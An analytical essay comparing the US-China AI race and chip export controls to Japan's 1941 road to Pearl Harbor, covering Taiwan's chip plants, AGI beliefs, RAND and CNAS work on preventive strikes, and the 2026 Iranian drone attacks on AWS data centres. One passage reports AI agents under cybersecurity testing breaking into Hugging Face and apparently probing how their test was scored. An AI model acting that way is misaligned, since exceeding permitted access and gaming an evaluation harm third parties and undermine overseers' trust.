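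Chip controls therefore resemble Japan's naval problem much more than its fuel problem. The growth of the American fleet made Japan's admirals anxious, but it was the oil embargo that gave them a deadline measured in months. A government with a shrinking share of compute can wait another quarter to see whether its own factories improve or the United States changes its policy.

China can also keep making progress with a fixed fleet of chips. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. After two years, the fixed fleet of 20 units could do what would have taken 160 at the start. The leader benefits from better methods too, so China would not catch up, but it could keep reaching levels the leader had passed earlier. This helps explain how Chinese developers with about a tenth of the world's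 compute can stay within months of the American ones.

There are two reasons not to take too much comfort from this. The first is that the leading models may need a minimum amount of compute. CSIS thinks China can assemble enough chips to match American training runs of 100,000 chips and probably several times that, but it expects a single leading model to need millions by 2030 if current trends continue. On this view Washington isn't trying for a perfect embargo and only has to keep raising the price of entry until improvised fleets can't meet it. A Chinese planner who accepted the forecast would have something like a fuel date after all, though a distant and uncertain one. (Chips also wear out or become obsolete, and operators replace them every three to six years, so no fleet stays fixed for long.)

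Shares of the world's compute may also come to matter more. Parrack argues that as AI takes over research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and so progress faster. Six percent of the world's compute may be enough to follow a leader whose progress depends on a few thousand human engineers, but it might be hopelessly inadequate against a leader with nine times as many automated researchers. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, a slow decline in their share would start to look like the sudden loss of power that is dangerous in Powell's model.

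### Taiwan as the oil of the Indies

Taiwan's chip factories are the nearest counterpart to the oilfields that Japan set out to seize. They package nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, and one company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. These factories, rather than any data centre, may be the most valuable compute target in the world.

Taiwan's chip industry is a much worse target for capture than an oilfield. Japan could hope to repair damaged wells and ship out the crude. An invader of Taiwan most likely couldn't run the chip plants it captured, because they depend on Dutch machines that need constant servicing, on imported chemicals and software, and on thousands of engineers who might leave or refuse to work. The owners could also disable the plants.

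But China could gain from a war in Taiwan without running the plants. In the earlier example, if China adds 5 units of its own chips each year while its rival's 80 keep doubling, after two years China has 30 units out of 350, or 9 percent. If the Taiwanese plants stopped work at the start and the rival could get no chips anywhere else, China would have 30 out of 110, or 27 percent. The assumption that the rival has no other source is too strong, since TSMC also has plants in Arizona and Samsung makes chips in South Korea. Still, burnt-out oilfields would have been useless to Japan in 1941, whereas idle chip plants would help whichever country had been getting the fewest chips from them.

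Controls increase the danger to Taiwan's chip plants by reducing what China would lose if the plants stopped running. If China could buy freely from Taiwan, an attack on the plants would cut off its own growth along with America's. With the controls in place, the United States would bear most of the loss of AI chips. Licensed H200 sales, smuggling and overseas rental counteract this effect, because Chinese developers who rely on them have a stake in keeping the plants running. An American official who wants to protect Taiwan therefore has a reason to leave China some legal supply, even though every chip sold narrows the American lead.

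The controls probably raise China's incentive to move on Taiwan a little, because they increase what China would gain if Taiwan's chip plants stopped running. Several things limit this effect. China's factories still use huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips. An invasion could also bring war with the United States and a risk of nuclear escalation, which would far outweigh a few years of advantage in compute. And Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, so chips are unlikely to decide whether it attacks, though they could affect when. Fear of falling behind permanently favours moving early, but growing domestic production gives China a reason to wait until it can do without Taiwan's chips.

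### Do the controls provoke, or buy time?

Supporters of the controls first argue that they help protect the US lead. CNAS argues that a country with more compute can train better models, deploy them more widely and run more of the experiments that lead to further advances, so its advantage may keep growing. AI companies have made the same argument. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the American developer Anthropic called for tighter controls in July 2026. It warned that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic competes with those rivals, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. Distillation also needs far fewer chips than building a leading model from scratch, so chip controls are poorly suited to stopping it.

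A lead could also slow the race, which is the better argument on safety grounds. Parrack thinks the United States could develop its most advanced AI more slowly without losing its lead, because its real edge over China is in compute, not in a few months of research. If so, controls that protect that edge give American developers time to be careful. But nothing forces developers to use the time that way, and the argument fails if the controls don't work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to gain ground without speeding up the whole buildout, though in the same paper they urge those democracies to build faster.

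Critics think the controls are creating the competitor they were supposed to prevent. In *Export Controls*, William Reinsch of CSIS judged that the controls would work in the short run but could well leave the United States weaker in the long run. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, an article for investors, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls may be giving Huawei and its competitor Cambricon a home market that subsidies never could have given them. CNAS, which supports controls, also warns that relying on them too heavily encourages rival supply chains, and notes that China has put nearly $100 billion into chips through one state fund.

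So far the evidence favours supporters of the controls on the size of the lead. Four years after the first chip controls, the American share of new compute is still rising, though this doesn't show what would have happened without them. China was subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so the controls have probably sped up a policy Beijing already wanted. A $70 billion market would give Huawei the money to improve its chips, but they are not yet as good as Nvidia's.

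The complaint that controls speed up China's self-sufficiency and the complaint that they provoke China can be true only at different times, because a China that makes its own chips has less to fear from an embargo and less reason to attack anyone. The dangerous period would be the years when the controls are hurting China and domestic chips can't yet replace what it has lost. By most of these estimates, that period includes the present.

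Supporters argue that export controls make the race safer by giving the leader time to be careful. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a follower is less likely to attack while it thinks it can still win, the controls may also increase the danger by convincing the follower that it has lost.

Beijing's known responses to chip controls since 2022 have been economic: subsidies, limits on rare earths, bargaining, and smuggling that it has at least failed to stop. Those four years are real evidence against the idea that chip controls lead quickly to violence, but much weaker evidence about the stricter policy that began with the rule on rented compute. On 5 December 2026 that rule had been in force for 16 days, about as long as the quiet spell in August 1941 that seems to have persuaded Washington its oil embargo was working.

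## Who fears being overtaken in AI, and who could order an attack

Countries often fall behind in important technologies without going to war. Some strategists think AI is different because they expect the first country with AGI to gain a lead that nobody else can close. This belief is most visible in the United States, which is ahead. China is behind and under export controls, but shows fewer signs of sharing it. In 1941 Japan was both losing its supplies and planning an attack, but in AI one country may be losing supplies while another plans an attack.

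### The case for a lasting lead

The belief depends on AI taking over AI research. Once AI systems can design better ones, each generation speeds up work on the next, and the leader can run many copies of its best artificial researcher at once. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve the chips it runs on and help make more of them. They cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress could well happen in a decade. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

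To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would also have to neutralise that country's nuclear weapons. People who hold this belief suppose that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The leader could then make threats without fearing nuclear retaliation.

Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI will greatly speed up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

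The idea has also spread in American politics. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the change to 2021 and 2022, when general concern about the misuse of AI turned into concern about China. Officials and advisers came to fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain what the article calls "unspecified advantages", a fear that is hard to disprove because it is so vague.

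Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this self-reinforcing process are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. Agents that write code are a long way from AI that runs its own research. But an official in Beijing who already feared a runaway American lead could see their spread as the start of one, and would struggle to find out how much they speed up the work.

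### Why the lead might not last, or might not matter

Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI because countries can take countermeasures. A country that fears for its missiles can hide them better, move them more often or build more of them, and only a few have to survive for an attack to be disastrous for the attacker. Fearon thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome all these measures, and doubts that anyone can usefully reason about an intelligence we cannot conceive of.

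Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm them to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the danger as negligible, but a much weaker reason to attack, since a government would have to risk nuclear war over a weapon its own experts couldn't describe.

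CNAS doubts a different step, from having AGI to having power over others. Jacob Stokes, who wrote its August 2026 report, lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- the political effects of all these.

To gain power from AGI, a state would have to apply it to particular tasks, and the AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. AGI could also reduce a country's power, and loss of control is the clearest example. The first country to build AGI would probably be the first to suffer if it lost control of it, so winning the race could leave that country weaker.

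A follower might also catch up by copying. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived, and CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the loser of the race can still recover, and a country that can recover has a reason not to attack. But if AGI improved itself quickly, a stolen model would soon be out of date. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute could also run far fewer copies of it.

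Given these objections, reaching AGI a few months early seems unlikely to produce a permanent, disarming lead. The objections would do less to calm a crisis because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, even an unjustified fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack.

### Does Beijing share the belief?

In the Pearl Harbor comparison, China takes the place of Japan, so the comparison depends heavily on what China's leaders think AGI would do. CNAS examines Chinese policy through four "lenses" and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. AGI is not yet the guiding aim in China that it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never be. Rendall and colleagues also find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, say AGI is their goal, but a company's goal is poor evidence of what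 the Politburo expects.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collects arguments for and against the idea that China would sabotage American AI. The first premise of that idea is that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Without that expectation, China would lose most of its motive, because it could fall years behind and still have no reason to think that a war would leave it better off.

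But Beijing could pick up the belief from Washington. A Chinese leader who considers superintelligence fanciful can still see that American politicians want to dominate through it, and may prepare for that ambition whatever the state of the technology. Panellists at a meeting on AGI and global risk cautioned against describing the competition as a simple or symmetrical race, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). Their advice was good both for accuracy and because a country that often hears it is in a race for world power may start to act as if it were.

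### Counting ships and measuring intelligence

Japan's admirals could forecast American naval strength from an Act of Congress that listed the ships to be built. They were right that the gap would widen enormously, and were wrong only about how many ships Japan would lose in the war.

Nobody has a comparable list for AI. Naval attachés might have disagreed about how good a battleship was, but they would have agreed on whether it had been launched. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The experts in the 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few hold that it has already arrived.

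Chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure, but the number of chips is only a rough guide to abilities, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with about a tenth of the world's compute. Participants in the FAS meeting thought that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, were a poor basis for judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. Those are better questions, but a foreign intelligence service would find them much harder to answer, because the evidence is inside a developer's offices.

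The arrival of AGI might itself be hard to notice. CNAS divides the future into four phases:

1. Both countries pursue AGI.
2. One country is close to it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

Stokes warns that the phases could blur if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. Leaders who planned to attack in the second phase would then have to recognise a moment that may have no clear signs, or that they may have missed.

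RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of its research on preventive attack that an Argentine defence university reposted, notes that this uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unknown. In 1941 Japan's planners could tell the Emperor roughly when the fuel would run out, and the chiefs of staff used that estimate to set a date for deciding on war. An AI planner who can't say whether a rival is six months or ten years from AGI would have trouble getting a cabinet to accept such a deadline, but would also have trouble disproving a false alarm.

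### RAND's study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct study of the question. They ask what would follow politically if progress continued, setting aside whether AGI is technically near. They identify variables that shape the risk of preventive war, apply them to AGI, and work through three scenarios in which pressure to attack might lead to war. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but higher if a state is trying to preserve its own AGI monopoly than if it is trying to stop a rival from getting one.

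RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which describes its subject a little more broadly, as pressure for "preventive military action". Such action could include a raid that does not lead to war.

The finding about monopolies counts against the Pearl Harbor comparison, in which the weaker country strikes before it is too late. A few differences between having AGI and trying to catch up probably help explain the finding. A country with AGI knows from experience what AGI can do, while a follower has to guess. The holder might also use its AGI to find targets or break into computers, which would make its attack more likely to succeed. A rival still building AGI would have none to defend itself or retaliate with.

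However, a country that loses a monopoly loses less than one that comes under another country's monopoly. The United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and let it end without attacking. Burdette and Demelash draw on research about nuclear proliferation, in which the likely attacker is usually the stronger state, such as Israel facing Iraq in 1981 or America facing China in 1963. Those cases would be a weaker guide if AGI spread less visibly than reactors.

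Rendall and colleagues also doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over work that looks harmless, and they say a strike might fail. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Even so, Rendall and colleagues treat preventive war as a serious danger, and they expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose MAIM, are at the alarmed end and expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Part of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), writing in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, sums up RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials must understand how much AI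 could change to prepare for it, but that understanding may make them readier to attack.

### What people recommended in an exercise

RAND has tried to observe this effect in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants advise the American president through a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from the intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

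Participants' recommendations depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected it to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

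This is modest evidence, since participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their decisions, and Predd and colleagues do not list military strikes among the main recommendations. But it supports Mueller's point that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts. The participants all had the same intelligence reports, and they disagreed because they came with different ideas about AGI.

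The wish to skip procedure is the most worrying result. Japan's leaders reopened the question of war in October 1941 and argued about it for more than a week, which gave the doubters their best chance. An American government that thought it had a few weeks to respond to AGI might not allow its doubters that much time. Participants did ask for one useful safeguard, which was for the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

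### The country that is ahead discusses striking first

The CNAS report brought the idea of the United States bombing Chinese data centres into the news in September 2026. Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, considered what Washington should do if China made a surprise breakthrough and was about to reach AGI first, or had already done so. The options included diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Some of those strikes would come before China had AGI, so they would be preventive.

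Much of the press coverage made this sound more like a recommendation than it was. The headlines of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) and Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) both include the word "consider", but Wilkins's article opens by describing the idea as bombing the competition "to smithereens". A week later, an article by Collins (2026) had the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which presents the option as an instruction.

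The summary that CNAS published with the report is much tamer than the report's body and does not mention bombing. In the summary, Stokes recommends that the United States "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins quotes a blunter sentence from the body: "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report as calling bombing data centers the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

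So Stokes asked the government to plan for a strike and warned how dangerous one would be, but did not urge it to attack. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. But once an agency has drawn up a target list and a standard of evidence, an attack is easier to order. Japan's raid on Hawaii also began as a plan, months before the country's leaders decided on war.

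Chinese-language media noticed quickly. On 4 September the news site Guancha (观察者网) published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary whose headline says that an American think tank had actually proposed attacking Chinese data centres and calls this "extremely reckless". The Chinese-Canadian site 华侨网 ran the same commentary that day as *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026). The word "reckless" came from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who objected to striking data centres on the basis of how China might or might not use them in future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

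The commentary concedes that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but argues that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. This media commentary doesn't show what Chinese officials concluded, but they can read the report themselves. In 1941 Japan's leaders inferred what America would do from airfields and staff talks. Chinese officials could infer much more from a published discussion of how to attack their data centres.

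The table sets out how the parts of Japan's position divide between the two countries.

| | Japan in 1941 | China in 2026 | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Ahead in the Pacific, about to fall far behind | Some months behind in models, far behind in compute | Ahead in both |
| Supplies | Had lost most of its oil imports | Under chip controls, with partial substitutes | Imposes the chip controls |
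| Main fear | Ruin or submission | American dominance, if its leaders expect AGI soon | A Chinese breakthrough that ends the American lead |
| Planning for an attack | Leaders set a deadline for war | No publicly known plan to strike American data centres | A prominent think tank urges officials to study the option |

The United States openly discusses an attack but lacks the other pressures. It isn't losing supplies, and its share of the world's compute is rising, so it has no closing window of opportunity that would force a decision this year. A sudden Chinese success could change that. Wilkins takes the report's phrase "laggard state" to mean a United States that China had overtaken, and quotes Stokes's suggestion that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. A country used to leading might find second place harder to accept than one that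 has never led.

The reasoning about a laggard state would apply equally to China, which would be in that position sooner if present trends continue. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Leaders in either capital could find that idea attractive, and they could be wrong about how the other side would respond.

### Who would have to agree

Eight men in Tokyo shared the decision to go to war, and the constitution let any minister bring down the government. One person therefore could not easily impose a war or prevent one, and Konoe failed when he tried to prevent it.

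Authority is much more concentrated in both countries today. The American president commands the armed forces and can order a strike without a declaration of war from Congress, as several presidents have done. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which controls China's forces. Either leader could stop an attack the generals wanted. The danger is that the decision would depend so heavily on one person's idea of AGI, which advisers may hesitate to correct.

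Leaders' actions may be a better guide to their views on AI than their statements. Trump's slogan suggests a winner-takes-all contest, but he also agreed to let China buy H200 chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Someone who expected AGI to decide which country ruled the world would probably not have made that deal. Leaders who bargain over AI as a commercial asset are unlikely to risk nuclear war over it, at least until their view of it changes.

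### When the developer is a company

Japan's navy belonged to the state, but most leading AI developers are private companies. The Hoover Institution paper describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among about five companies, though it says there could be as few as two companies or as many as a dozen. IAPS writes that treating each country as a single decision-maker, as some analysts do, is somewhat accurate for China, but that in the United States many independent companies make the key decisions about AI.

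A company could fear being overtaken at least as much as a government does. It could lose its customers and its best engineers in a year, and its founders may believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will shape the future. But a company has no armed forces, and no nuclear arsenal or loyal electorate to protect its executives if it attacked a competitor. They would face prison if the company damaged a competitor's data centre, and in the United States even breaking into the computers would be a federal crime.

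Companies also have easier ways to cope with defeat than countries do. A developer that falls behind can merge with a rival, sell itself or hire the people who overtook it. It may also depend on a rival's hardware, in which case an attack could damage its own computing supply. Anthropic, for example, uses chips and data centres supplied by Google, whose Gemini models compete with its own. A literal Pearl Harbor by one company against another is therefore far-fetched, although covert sabotage or theft of a model is easier to imagine.

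Sabotage across borders would be more dangerous. If an American company secretly damaged a Chinese developer's compute, Beijing might well assume that Washington had approved it, and would have little reason to believe a denial. The company would be exposing its whole country to a risk that the country had not agreed to take.

An attack might not need a human order. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. An investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, so rivalry between companies played no part. But if the target had been a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Chinese officials would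 have had to decide how to respond to the damage before anyone had investigated the motive.

A company's fear of being overtaken could more realistically lead to an attack through its influence on its government. Companies already try to influence how officials see the race. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter chip controls, and in August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both companies would profit from such policies, and both may also believe what they say. Neither is publicly known to have asked for a military strike, and it would be wrong to treat a request for export controls as a request for a strike.

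Japan's army and navy show how an organisation's interests can push a country towards war even if nobody intends to start one. The navy had justified its ships by pointing to the American threat for so long that it could not easily admit it was unable to beat the United States. An AI company that has raised billions of dollars by promising AGI is in a slightly similar position. It gains from persuading officials that AGI is near and will be decisive, and loses if it tells them that the technology may disappoint or that a competitor could copy it within months.

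AI companies differ greatly from Japan's army and navy, which controlled the weapons and could bring down a cabinet. An AI company can only lobby, and its competitors may contradict it. American companies also disagree about policy; Nvidia, for example, makes money by selling chips to China, so its interests conflict with Anthropic's. Japan's army and navy quarrelled as well, but they settled their differences by agreeing to attack in two directions at once.

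The government's dependence on companies for information is a closer parallel. In the RAND exercise, participants had to judge a company's claim to have reached AGI while that company was asking them for help. In November 1941, Japan's civilian ministers likewise had to rely on the armed services' forecasts of shipping losses, which they had no independent way to test.

An outside evaluator such as METR gives today's governments an independent assessment, which those ministers lacked. Its value depends on how much companies let the evaluator see and publish. Companies have a defensible reason to withhold evidence about their progress, because competitors could use it. But a foreign government that reads only the conclusion has to guess at the rest, and if it is frightened, it will probably overestimate how far the companies have got.

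## What a strike achieves: the fleet in Hawaii and the data centre

A government frightened enough to consider a strike would still have to work out how long it would delay its rival. In 1941 Japan's navy wanted a delay of about six months. An attacker hoping to keep a rival from AGI would need a longer delay or a decisive way to use the time.

### Six months in the Pacific

Japan raided Hawaii to protect the flank of its advance south, because the Pacific Fleet could have sailed west to attack Japan's troopships or the sea lanes behind them. If the fleet stayed out of action for six months, Japan expected to hold the oilfields and a ring of island bases before it had to fight a major naval battle.

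Japan roughly kept to this schedule. Singapore surrendered in February 1942, the Dutch East Indies in March, and the last large American garrison in the Philippines in May. But the raid may have contributed little to this success. Under American war plans, the Pacific Fleet was to raid the Marshall Islands, not rescue the Philippines, and the fleet had too few tankers to do much more. The width of the Pacific would probably have caused most of the American delay even without the raid.

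The raid also did less lasting damage than the sinkings suggest. All eight battleships except *Arizona* and *Oklahoma* fought again, and three left Hawaii under their own power within two weeks. The harbour was shallow, so salvage crews could raise ships that the navy would have lost for good in deep water, though the last did not return to service until 1944. The United States replaced the destroyed aircraft within weeks. None of the fleet's three carriers was in port. Japan's pilots left the repair shops, the submarine base and about 4.5 million barrels of fuel oil almost untouched. Chester Nimitz, who took command at the end of December 1941, later said that losing the fuel would have lengthened the war by two years.

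At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, six months after the raid, American carriers sank four of the six Japanese carriers that had launched it.

The political result was much worse for Japan than the military one. Roosevelt had not been sure that Congress would go to war over British and Dutch colonies, but Congress declared war the day after the raid, with one dissenting vote. Japan's leaders had counted on a bloody island-by-island campaign to wear Americans down until they settled, and the raid made a settlement much less likely. Record observes that Japan had chosen a geographically limited war against a country that could wage total war on the Japanese home islands. He quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who thought Japan's best option after Pearl Harbor was to sue for peace immediately, while it could still bargain with the threat of some years of resistance.

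### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

No country is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI programme, but Iran has bombed data centres for other reasons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the attacks as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind.

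AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires, according to Fortune (2026). The company divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate sites that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because the drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones at the same time. AWS listed 25 interrupted services and 34 others with problems, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*.

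People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Many companies recovered quickly by moving their services elsewhere. The business news site EnterpriseAM reported that the delivery firm Talabat, the ride-hailing firm Careem and several financial apps were running again. EnterpriseAM brought back its own website by switching to another AWS region and restoring missing data by hand.

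Amazon's recovery of the sites themselves went badly. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, taking the whole region offline. At the end of that month Amazon expected restoration to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 21 July Iran attacked the Bahrain site again and claimed to have destroyed it with cruise missiles, though Amazon had moved its operations out in early April (Morales, 2026, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). In September AWS announced that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

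Six months without a full recovery is a poor guide to how long repairs take in peacetime, because Iran kept attacking. The loss was also small for a company of Amazon's size. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and that AWS said most customers had re-established themselves in other regions.

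Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified the strikes by citing Amazon's support for the American military. Iranian state television said the attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March, found no clear way that bombing the centres would identify their role, and no public evidence that any military was using them.

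*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life, and had little confidence that it could weaken American or Israeli forces. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* says that Iran may simply have chosen the buildings because they were easy to hit, being large, fragile and without air defences of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and only a handful struck data centres.

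Iran's enemies hit back at the same kind of target. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. By August, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also covers attacks in Russia and Ukraine. The Gulf states have kept investing in AI, but insurance for data centres has become much more expensive.

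### Why these strikes are a poor precedent

Iran was already being bombed when it hit Amazon's data centres, so the strikes added little to the harm it could expect. In the model of a strike on compute, Iran's losses from striking, k, were close to zero. For a government that started a war by bombing a rival's data centre, k would include all the losses it expected from the war.

Iran also had a different aim. An attacker who wants to stop people paying for groceries succeeds within a day, even if the bank recovers within a week, but a preventive attack on an AI programme fails if the programme recovers that quickly. Amazon's customers moved easily, which did not matter much to Iran but ought to discourage anyone who wants a lasting delay.

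The targets were also in small countries within easy range of Iran's drones. In a June 2026 article on data centre warfare for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write that the United States and China will keep most of their data centres inside their own borders. They expect this to protect the sites from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks".

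The legal case for attacking an AI programme would be weaker too. Even during a war, according to Just Security, destroying a data centre must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, not a speculative one. Past use for training a military AI system does not make a site a lawful target either. A lawyer could defend an attack on a centre running an enemy's targeting software far more easily than an attack on one that might produce AGI in two years.

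### What survives the loss of a data centre

A successful strike would destroy chips, the building around them, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Surviving chips may sit idle until crews restore power and cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) stresses how much value a single facility now holds and describes training clusters as "costly and slow to reconstitute".

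The trained models would probably survive. Amazon's customers permanently lost only data they had stored in one place, and a developer can easily keep copies of its most valuable file at distant sites. An interrupted training run can restart from its last saved copy, so the developer loses only the work done since then. Most of its researchers work in offices elsewhere, and they would still know what they had learned from earlier experiments. They could keep looking for ways to train models with less compute, though they would have fewer chips for testing ideas.

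The supply of new chips would survive as well, unless the attacker also stopped the plants in Taiwan. A fast-growing developer has bought most of its compute recently, so continued deliveries would soon replace what it lost. Suppose that a developer's compute grows as fast as the world's has since 2022, about 3.3-fold a year, and that a strike destroys a fraction f of it. If new chips keep arriving on the old schedule, its compute after t years, as a multiple of what it had before the strike, is

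3.3^t − f

The developer is back to its old size after t years, when 3.3^t equals 1 + f. If it lost everything (f = 1), that would take seven months. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the developer has room and power for only half the new chips.

| Share of compute lost | Time to regain the old size, all new chips in use | Time if only half the new chips can be used |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months |
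| 50% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 11 months |

The developer would still be behind its original plan, but the gap would shrink as the lost chips became a smaller part of a growing total. If a developer lost all its chips and put every new one into use, it would be seven months behind after seven months, but less than two months behind a year after that.

Recovery would probably be harder than these figures suggest. The developer would need somewhere to put the chips, and Brookings notes that securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. A government could order other companies to share their sites, but there may be little spare capacity. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes experts who think the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare computing capacity to replace wartime losses.

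Every month also counts equally in these figures. If AI were doing most of the research, each month would matter much more, so a strike would achieve most when the attacker was most afraid. But to use the delay, the attacker would have to overtake its rival before the rival rebuilt. A follower with a tenth of the compute might not manage that in seven months, and would then have to strike again at a rival that was expecting it.

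### One giant site or many smaller ones

How long a strike sets a developer back depends heavily on how many sites share its compute. Suppose an attacker has a 70 percent chance of destroying any site it attacks. If the developer keeps everything in one place, a single attack sets it back about five months on average, using the faster recovery in the table. If the developer divides the same compute among ten sites and the attacker can reach two of them, the average setback is a little over a month. The attacker could go after all ten, but that would look like the start of a general war, and its chance of destroying every site would be under 3 percent if the attempts are independent.

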